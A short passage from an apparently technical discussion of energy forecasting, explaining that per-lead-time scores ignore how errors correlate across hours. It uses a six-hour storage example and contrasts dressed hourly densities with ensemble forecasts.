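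Finally, all of these comparisons scored each lead time separately, so they don't measure uncertainty over several hours together. Suppose the errors in each of six hours have a standard deviation of 0.10 of capacity. The error of the six-hour total has a standard deviation of 0.24 if the hourly errors are independent and 0.60 if they are perfectly correlated. An operator deciding how much energy to keep in storage needs to know which is closer to the truth. Dressed hourly densities don't contain that information, so the forecaster has to use the archive to estimate it separately. An ensemble does contain it, at least for the weather, because each member is a complete sequence of hours. But real conversion errors, such as those from a broken turbine, often last for days, and dressing the members with independent errors each hour misses this.
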